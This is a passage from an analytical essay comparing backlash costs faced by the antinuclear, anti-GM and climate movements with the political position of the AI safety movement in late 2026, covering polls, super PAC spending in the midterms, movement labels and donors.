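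The best argument against blaming the antinuclear movement for the shortage of new American reactors comes from the period since 2000. Companies have canceled plans for more than 30 reactors in that time and built only three, according to the MIT Climate Portal (2026). For much of the period most Americans supported nuclear energy and protests were small, but gas was cheap and the new projects ran over budget. Rules dating from the 1970s may have contributed, so the movement may still be partly responsible.

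The movement's record looks worst on fossil fuels. Many leading environmentalists of the 1970s openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary measure. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that nuclear capacity reduces air pollution and the number of coal plants. But Qian also finds that nuclear growth slowed most after Chernobyl in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, and suspects that energy companies had captured the politicians. The coal industry may therefore deserve some of the blame that environmentalists get.

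Activists thus probably raised the cost of American reactors and stopped a few of them, but the industry would have shrunk sharply without them. Koomey doubts anyone will ever be able to divide the blame exactly.

### The deaths attributed to Germany's phase-out

Germany is a better test of this criticism, because its reactors were already running and the decision to close them was political. A government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a phase-out soon after taking office in 1998. Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident, when about 250,000 people demonstrated. Eight of the 17 reactors closed in 2011.

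Jarvis and colleagues wanted to know what had replaced them. They used hourly data to train a computer model to predict what each German power plant would have produced with and without the closures that took place up to 2017. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives the results, here in terawatt-hours a year:

| | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86 | 139 |
| Coal | 279 | 244 |
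| Gas and oil | 51 | 42 |
| Renewables and other | 176 | 176 |
| Net exports | 17 | 27 |

Coal thus replaced about two thirds of the lost nuclear output. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, a number that soon appeared in headlines, including one in the Washington Examiner. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths. In the version they published in 2022, they lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion. They still concluded that the phase-out was worth it only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

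Campaigners have produced larger figures. WePlanet, a pro-nuclear environmental group, blamed the phase-out for 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming that coal had replaced 98% of the lost output. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes, less than a third of WePlanet's figures.

Defenders of the phase-out often reply that German coal use has fallen anyway. The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* notes that coal supplied 25% of the country's electricity in the month before the last reactors closed and 24% a year later, while the share of renewables rose from 53% to 60%. These figures refute predictions that coal would boom, but they don't address the criticism that coal would have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open.

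A better objection is to the table's figure for renewables, which is the same in both columns. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, argues that closing reactors made room for wind and solar power and won them political support. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) likewise calls it revisionist history to assume that Germany would have built as many renewables if it had closed coal plants first. To have done no harm to the air, the phase-out would have had to add renewable power equal to most of the 53 terawatt-hours the reactors would have produced, or nearly a third of all the renewable power in the table. That seems too much, since Germany's main subsidies for renewables dated from 2000 and continued whether or not a reactor closed. But if the phase-out added even a tenth, the number of deaths would be noticeably lower.

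Some of the financial claims are much weaker. Jan Emblemsvåg calculated in 2024 that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues point out in *Critical response to the scientific article* that he counted both what owners spent on wind and solar plants and the subsidies that reimbursed them. They compare this to a student who pays €300 a month for a car, gets €200 of it from their parents, and concludes that the car costs €500.

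### What the reproach cost the anti-nuclear movement

Public sympathy for a movement depends on more than public feeling about the technology it opposes. After the Three Mile Island accident seemed to prove the anti-nuclear movement right, the share of Americans who sympathized with it rose by only four points, according to Resources. Given how little the accident increased sympathy for the movement, a study of air pollution may not make it unpopular.

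Germany's Greens had the most reason to fear the reproach. They won 10.7% of the vote in the 2009 federal election, 14.7% in 2021 and 11.6% in 2025, after three years in an unpopular government during which the last reactors closed. Their membership rose from about 59,000 in 2011 to more than 150,000 in early 2025. BUND, a large environmental group that had fought nuclear power since the 1970s, also grew over the decade after Fukushima. Both might have grown faster without the reproach, but there is no sign that members left in large numbers.

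The nuclear phase-out did hurt the Greens in other ways. In 2022, with Russian gas cut off, their economy minister had to defend closing working reactors, and agreed to keep the last three open for an extra three and a half months. In 2024 the Bundestag set up a committee to investigate whether the ministry had considered a longer extension fairly. The party spent much of its time in office arguing about a policy it had regarded as settled for 20 years.

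American environmental groups have lost influence over nuclear policy more clearly than they have lost supporters. In 2016 Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council helped negotiate an agreement to close the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant by 2025. In 2022 California's Democratic-controlled legislature voted to keep it open for up to five more years. But the same legislature continued to work with environmental groups on most other subjects. The Sierra Club opposed nuclear power throughout the years when, by Nisbet's count, it received more climate money from foundations than any other group. It has lost many supporters since 2019, but that decline is mostly attributed to internal disputes.

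A few groups changed their position on nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of reactor safety, said in 2018 that the United States should help keep its safer reactors open until other low-carbon power could replace them. Finland's Greens had twice left a government over plans for new reactors, but in 2022 they endorsed nuclear power. The endorsement did not help them in the 2023 election. Their share of the vote fell from 11.5% to 7%, mainly because left-wing voters switched to the Social Democrats to keep the right out of power.

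Individuals have found it easier to change sides. Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace in Britain, endorsed nuclear power in 2009, and the columnist George Monbiot did so within days of the Fukushima accident. In 2022 Greta Thunberg said it was a mistake to close Germany's working reactors if the alternative was coal. The following year Ia Aanstoot, a teenage Swedish activist, led a campaign with the group now called WePlanet to persuade Greenpeace to drop its opposition, but Greenpeace refused. These defections may hurt Greenpeace more than attacks from industry do, because they come from people its supporters trust.

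There are several likely reasons why the movement has faced so few consequences. Nobody can identify the people who died from the extra coal smoke, so no grieving relatives organize against Greenpeace. An anti-nuclear group's supporters mostly agree with it about nuclear power, so it has few donations to lose from people who disagree. A group can also change its reasons without changing its position. Many now say that reactors are too slow and expensive to build, which is easier to defend in 2026 than the claim that they are too dangerous. Finally, people can blame many others, including Merkel, a conservative, who made the final decision to close Germany's reactors.

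### Golden Rice and the Nobel laureates

Opponents of GM crops face blunter criticism because the people who went without Golden Rice were poor children. The rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, and in 2005 they developed a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene. No country allowed farmers to grow it until 2021.

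In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop campaigning against GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular. They wrote that regulators had consistently found such crops as safe as any others, and asked how many poor people had to die before the world treated the opposition as a "crime against humanity". The biologist Richard Roberts, who organized the letter with Phillip Sharp, eventually collected over 150 signatures.

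Greenpeace answered that nobody was blocking Golden Rice, and that the rice had failed because it was still not ready after more than 20 years of research. It accused companies of exaggerating the rice's promise to win approval for more profitable GM crops, and said the real remedy was a more varied diet.

The letter and the reply were each partly right. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop in the Philippines, reported that the leading variety yielded less than the local rice it came from. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that problems like this had delayed the rice more than activists had. But protesters tore up a test field in the Philippines in 2013, and years of campaigning had encouraged governments to adopt the strict rules the developers had to satisfy. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost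 about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They counted from the early 2000s, before the improved version existed, so their figure is probably too high.

Greenpeace's claim that nobody was blocking Golden Rice became harder to defend in the Philippines. In December 2015, in a case Greenpeace had helped to bring, the Supreme Court there permanently stopped field trials of a GM eggplant that produces its own insecticide and struck down the government's rules for approving GM crops. It reversed itself seven months later because the trials had already ended. The government wrote new rules and approved Golden Rice for planting under them in July 2021. Farmers brought in the first sizable harvest the next year.

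Greenpeace, the farmers' group MASIPAG and others then asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops and barred their commercial planting until the developers proved the crops were safe. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is a reason for caution. Since only the Philippines had approved Golden Rice for farming, farmers could no longer legally grow it for sale in any country. Bangladesh still had not decided on an application it received in 2017.

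Eight years after scientists harshly and publicly rebuked it, Greenpeace could still win in court over the same crop. It did lose standing with many scientists, and Lynas, who had once helped destroy GM crops, had already apologized for doing so in a 2013 speech to British farmers. The letter may also have made it easier for European politicians to support lighter rules for gene editing. But the largest recent threat to Greenpeace's finances came from protests against an oil pipeline, not from its campaigns on GM crops or nuclear power. In 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered it to pay a pipeline company more than $660 million over those protests, which the judge later cut by almost half.

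India is the main exception. In 2014 the press obtained a report by the country's Intelligence Bureau that singled out Greenpeace and claimed that foreign-funded groups were reducing economic growth by two to three percentage points a year through campaigns against nuclear plants, coal and GM crops. In 2015 the government canceled Greenpeace India's permission to receive foreign funds, and after the authorities froze its bank accounts in 2018, the group dismissed many of its staff. The government was also restricting many groups that had never opposed nuclear power or GM crops, so it might have acted against Greenpeace anyway, but the charge of holding back development gave it a popular reason to do so.

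## Where AI safety stands on the four harms

As of late 2026, the AI safety movement has far more money to spend on politics than it had two years earlier, and most voters in both parties want stricter rules for AI. Its clearest loss is access to the White House. The larger danger is that regulating AI becomes a Democratic cause, since Democrats are leading the push in Congress.

### Two backlashes

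The push for regulation has provoked a backlash from part of the AI industry. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* describes the network as an effort to push back against AI regulation. Companies would have fought costly rules anyway. But the network's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, so the law probably provoked at least some of the spending.

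Far more people are angry at the AI industry, over jobs, electricity bills and the data centers being built near their homes. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states. The AI safety movement did little to provoke this backlash and is not its target, so it does not count as a backlash cost for the movement. The backlash could still hurt the movement by tying regulation to one party, or by changing what legislators think regulation is for.

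### Most Republican voters want regulation too

In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said it should. Polls in 2026 found majorities in both parties on several related questions:

- In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.
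- In June, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review process for AI models. The Star-Telegram reports this result from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.
- In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports.
- In October, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).
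- The same month, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The gaps between the parties range from 12 to 24 points, much smaller than the gap on climate change. Each pollster asked a different question, so the gaps do not show whether the parties are moving apart. Measuring that requires a pollster to ask the same question more than once, which Pew has done with two questions.

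Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2025, compared with 59% and 46% two years earlier. Republicans had become less concerned and Democrats more so. Pew presented this as the parties coming together, but if both trends continued, they would have moved apart again by now. The 22-point gap over the speed of AI in September 2026 fits that reading, as does Navigator's finding that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans are more anxious than hopeful.

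Pew's other question is about confidence. These are the percentages with little or none, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*:

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
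| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The reversal on government probably has little to do with AI, since the White House changed hands between the two polls. The change on companies is more worrying for the movement, because Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI companies equally in 2024 and were 12 points apart two years later. Some of that gap may also be a reaction to Trump, whom many technology executives have courted.

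Voters have not yet settled on which party they trust more on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in the same month, found a significant Democratic advantage. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. When a question names Trump, people seem to answer by party, whatever they think of AI.

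International AI policy already divides the parties more than domestic AI rules do. A Fox News poll in May found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters cared particularly about staying ahead of countries such as China. An international treaty to slow AI development would therefore divide voters by party more easily than a law on testing models before release.

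### The sponsors are mostly Democrats

Democrats lead two of the three main federal bills on the most advanced AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Republican members of Congress reflected their voters, we would expect many more of them to sponsor these bills.

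Republicans have supported AI safety measures before. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Some state Republicans also want safeguards. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pushed unsuccessfully for an AI "bill of rights", and that the Trump administration told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of Trump's AI plan, told Politico that most Republican voters do not accept that no regulation is best.

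Trump is the obvious reason for the difference between Republican voters and Republicans in Congress. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he has resisted slowing AI down because he fears losing ground to China. A Republican legislator who sponsors a safety bill has to oppose the president, and few Republican voters care enough about AI to reward that. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for Washington tripled in ten months, but only to 21%, compared with 61% for inflation.

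For now, party identity is a risk for the movement, and it has begun to do harm only in Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so they can put their bills on the agenda. To enact them, they still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

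### What AI money did in the midterms

By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Industry groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

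Most of the money went to primaries. The two largest networks are Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which has received large donations from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

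Bores ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan, whose combined total is slightly higher than Sledge's. Bores finished second in the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry thus defeated the legislator it most wanted to defeat, but the winner was no friendlier to it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported afterward that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced", and that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters.

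In the general election, both networks supported candidates from both parties. Gage names these results, leaving out Leading the Future's other wins in safe seats:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the AI money does. In one Florida district, the networks backed opposing candidates, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat with industry support, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

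Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a swing that large hides any small effect of advertising. Suppose, using invented figures, that the national mood moved every district six points toward the Democrats and a super PAC's advertisements moved one district by one point. If that district was decided by four points, the advertisements did not change who won. To detect their effect, a researcher would have to compare the result with those in similar districts that had no AI money. Even that comparison could mislead, because super PACs choose their races, and an incumbent who is already in trouble is an attractive target.

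Two other groups that attack candidates friendly to the industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had the best apparent record. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general election targets lost, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's. One person was on both lists, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, whose defeats the Democratic wave may explain. The wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but one race is not much evidence.

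The elections may affect party identity more through who is left in Congress. Public First supported Republicans because it wanted allies in both parties, but only one of the five that Gage names, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won. Its new allies are mostly Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bills and won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up.

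### "Doomer", "effective altruist" and "safety"

Nobody appears to have tested the movement's vocabulary as researchers tested "climate" and "GMO". The evidence of stigma consists mostly of remarks by insiders.

The evidence of a damaged label is strongest for "effective altruist". Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible, supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who said that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil", while Silicon Valley considers them almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026) reports that Trump's allies have begun a new line of attack against Anthropic and safety advocates with ties to EA. Most other people have never heard of EA. Akshyae Singh,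 who trains video creators to explain AI risks, told Transformer that the usual reaction is "Who are you guys?" The label has therefore probably already harmed AI safety, but mainly in meetings with officials and executives.

"Doomer" is an insult that works by making people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe look like cranks. That is harder when 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Reuters/Ipsos poll likewise found that 62% of voters feared AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. As recently as 2025, according to Transformer, a poll put existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI. Respondents ranked their concerns in that poll but answered a direct question about this one in the newer polls, so concern may have grown less than the results suggest.

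Violence could make the insult last. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its director of public engagement about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Support for regulation has stayed high since the attack, but polls about policy do not measure what people think of the activists.

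The word "safety" seems to help more than it hurts. Leading the Future told Axios that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition, and Trump announced in the fall that several AI developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles. In 2025, however, the British and American governments dropped the word from the names of their AI safety institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Officials evidently thought "safety" suggested the wrong priorities, but both institutes continued testing models.

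### Who listens to safety advocates now

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. Large AI companies and investors had opposed it, and so had several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. If advocates had lost access because of the fight, we would expect Newsom and the legislature to have avoided the subject afterward.

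They returned to it within a year. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it in September 2025. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the law Bores had co-written, after negotiating changes. Both laws require less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so the first fight may have left advocates with weaker laws, but they kept their access in both states.

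The fight then moved to preemption in the summer of 2025, when congressional Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the provision. Child safety groups, musicians and state officials had also opposed it, so the vote is better evidence that the moratorium was unpopular than that safety advocates had influence. But it does show that Republican senators were willing to vote with those advocates.

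Trump pursued the same aim by executive order that December. AInauten's *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge*, a summary of an article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, says the order threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts if they regulated AI. An executive order cannot override a state law as an act of Congress can, and a later president could withdraw it. It could still discourage state legislators, much as the complaints against ASSIST discouraged tobacco campaigners.

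Safety advocates have already lost access to the White House, but backlash is only part of the reason. Some advocates close to the Biden administration would have lost their contacts after any Republican victory. The opposition to Utah's bill and the attacks on people with EA ties are better evidence of backlash, because both targeted the movement or its proposals.

The administration has nevertheless moved toward some of what advocates want. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, quickly made AI safety more visible in Washington, and that American and Chinese leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review. The voluntary principles he announced in the fall include independent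 audits but set no penalty for companies that don't comply. A movement can make progress on policy even while officials refuse to deal with it, if events persuade them that the problem is real. But its advocates then have little say over important details such as penalties.

Elsewhere, advocates have gained access to political figures. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. According to Transformer, the field had for years preferred private conversations with researchers, executives and a few policymakers to public campaigning. Some on the right are receptive too, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who has called for federal action.

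AI companies are divided over regulation, often internally. Ortutay and Sanders report that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Safety advocates who work at these companies can reach executives far more easily than an environmental group could reach an oil company's board. But their access depends on their employers, and outsiders may reasonably wonder whose interests they represent. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, told an earlier survey that if people worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, something might seem to have gone wrong.

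### Opposition brought in donors

Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026, according to an analysis given to Curi. AI safety had little organized election money during the fight over SB 1047. Public First started months after Leading the Future and was meant to counter it, so the industry's backlash seems to have attracted donors to the movement.

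At least one donor describes it that way. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's EA community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money and choose candidates. The cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily on elections in 2024, and he did not want politicians to become afraid to speak about AI as well. Guardrails Alliance has raised $11.7 million, and Gage lists employees of AI companies, a teachers' union and a professors' association among its supporters.

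These figures cover election spending and leave out most of the money for research, advocacy and training, which has long come from a few sources. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The danger of relying on so few sources became clear to the movement in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a fund it had financed for AI safety and other causes closed within days. Backlash did not cause that loss, but a similar one could do as much damage as any backlash.

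Much of the new money comes from the industry that the movement wants to regulate. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. That is almost as much as all the super PACs for stricter rules spent together. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The gift can still help the network's campaigns, because the network can use it for other costs and ask other donors to pay for the campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

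Donor money is therefore a gain so far, but an insecure one. Anthropic could change its mind about regulation or need its money for something else. Its competitors can also claim that a safety law serves Anthropic's business, which sounds more plausible, whether or not it is true, when Anthropic has helped pay for the campaign. A wider group of donors would protect the movement from both problems. Eliosoff and the unions supporting Guardrails are a start, but its donors who work at AI companies would probably have less to give if the industry declined.

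### Whether to join the revolt against data centers

Gage separates two groups that trackers of political spending usually combine as "pro-safety". The AI safety faction, which includes Public First, thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants both parties to support binding rules for the companies that build it. The faction Gage calls AI Populists, which includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, thinks the problem is who controls AI. It wants to make the industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

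The popular backlash has given the movement attention that it could not have bought. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result cannot show how many voters care about dangerous models and how many about their electricity bills. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each, but the safety and security option included online scams as well as threats to humanity.

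Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. He thinks their main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's general support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. The demands that draw crowds may also make poor safety policy. A town's ban on data centers, for example, may only move construction to another town, and it does not make companies test their models.

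Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, answers that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that whoever has organized supporters will shape the law. He argues that worries about jobs and surveillance can bring hundreds of people to a protest, while wealthy technologists' conversations about extinction cannot. The local ballot measures support his view on turnout and enthusiasm, but they are weaker evidence that the same voters would work for rules on testing AI models, which were not on the ballot.

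Joining the revolt could also speed up party sorting. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republican voters wanted to limit the construction of data centers, a gap of 26 points, compared with 19 points on stricter regulation. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Curi's report of opposition in districts of both parties suggests that Republican voters can be just as hostile when the building site is nearby. But voters who hear the complaint mostly from Democratic candidates may come to think of it as a Democratic one.

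Guardrails Alliance accepts some of that risk. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders and the Trump administration are on the wrong side of public opinion about AI, and that Democrats should boldly take the other side. Guardrails has also opposed some industry-backed Democrats, and others in the party warn that this could elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate. Public First needs Republican legislators to believe they can support AI safety without helping Democrats, which will become harder the more Thomas's strategy succeeds.

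## Which precedent fits AI safety best

No precedent fits AI safety on all four harms. Climate policy is the best guide to how AI could become a partisan issue, and tobacco control is the best guide to how advocates could lose access. The fight over GM food shows how a word can turn people against a technology, but that would mostly hurt AI companies. None of the four helps much in predicting what AI safety's donors will do. If AI outdoes human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, how soon a harm begins may also matter more than how long it lasts.

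### What makes a precedent fit

People often compare AI with an older technology because they already have a policy in mind. RAND, a research organization that compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, noted that people were using such comparisons to justify their proposals for governing AI.

A good precedent for backlash costs must involve the same kind of harm to a movement, a cause that could recur, and similar conditions. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, compares technologies by who was developing them and why people wanted to restrain them. Electricity and the printing press are poor precedents by this test, however widely AI spreads, because individual tinkerers developed them, while rich companies are racing to develop AI.

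This table adds conditions that affect who will fight a movement, and for how long:

| Condition | Climate, 2009 | Tobacco | Nuclear power | GM food | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stood to lose | Coal, oil and the states that depend on them | A few companies and southern growers | Utilities and reactor makers | A few seed companies | A few very rich companies and their investors |
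| Visible harm | Gradual | Many deaths | After accidents | None clear | Some, but no catastrophe |
| Experts | Agreed on the cause | Agreed on the harm | Divided over the risk | Mostly thought approved crops safe | Divided over the risk |
| Parties at the start | Already far apart | Split partly by region | Both mostly in favor | No party line | Voters close, Congress less so |
| Companies on both sides | Yes | Only late | Few | Some, such as supermarkets | Yes |
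| Rivalry with other countries | Strong | Weak | Some, over energy | Trade disputes | Very strong |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | About a decade per reactor | A few years | Months |

Agreement among experts probably matters least. Climate scientists agreed, but Republican voters still moved away from them, and European governments blocked GM crops that most scientists considered safe. AI experts do not agree anyway. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, with no simple division into two sides.

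Rivalry with other countries can defeat a policy without dividing the parties. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries such as China. The parties' starting positions and companies' interests are better guides than international rivalry to what happens to a movement.

### Climate as a warning about polarization

The most common lesson drawn from climate is to avoid polarization. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who began his career in environmental policy, as saying that climate became polarized in the United States and that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs."

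The climate precedent fits best if we compare AI now with climate change several years before the cap-and-trade bill. In 2001, Democratic and Republican voters were about as close on whether warming had begun as they are now on the less divisive AI questions. In both cases, Republican politicians were already much less friendly to the movement than their voters were.

Something like the conservative media's turn against Al Gore may also have begun. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of online attacks in September 2026 on people who warn about AI. The attackers accused them of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes, or to benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted these claims, which influenced several politicians and the White House. Johnston is a critic of the AI industry,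 so this is one side's account. But Republicans who mainly hear that AI safety is a left-wing campaign have a reason to oppose it that is unrelated to AI.

The comparison is weaker on what kept the climate split going. Republican politicians who favored carbon limits had to fear their own primary voters. Most Republican voters side with the AI safety movement, so a Republican legislator who supports safety rules has to fear Trump and the industry's money, but not yet the voters. No Republican state depends on AI companies the way Wyoming depends on coal, although states with many data centers may eventually. Republican opposition could fade after Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless voters have adopted it by then.

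Tobacco shows that a partisan campaign does not always leave a lasting split. According to Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of “big tobacco”*, Bill Clinton welcomed a fight with the cigarette companies before the 1996 election, and the 2000 Democratic platform had a section on teenage smoking. Mike Pence, the future vice president, wrote in 2000 that smoking doesn't kill. Yet in 2009 most Republican senators from outside the South voted for federal regulation, and in December 2019 Trump signed a law raising the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21.

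Slow Boring suggests that bans on indoor smoking drew little electoral backlash because most people don't smoke and dislike the smell. Michael Bloomberg's proposed limits on large sodas, which did nothing for bystanders, made much less progress. Rules on testing AI models are more like the soda limits, because voters would not notice a disaster that the rules had prevented. A partisan split over AI may therefore not heal as easily as the one over smoking.

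### Climate as a model for organizing

Some people want AI safety to copy the climate movement. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel, quoted in Transformer, recommended "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, makes a more careful case, arguing that climate groups with very different tactics, from shareholder votes to blocking roads, can still help one another because they share the goal of limiting warming.

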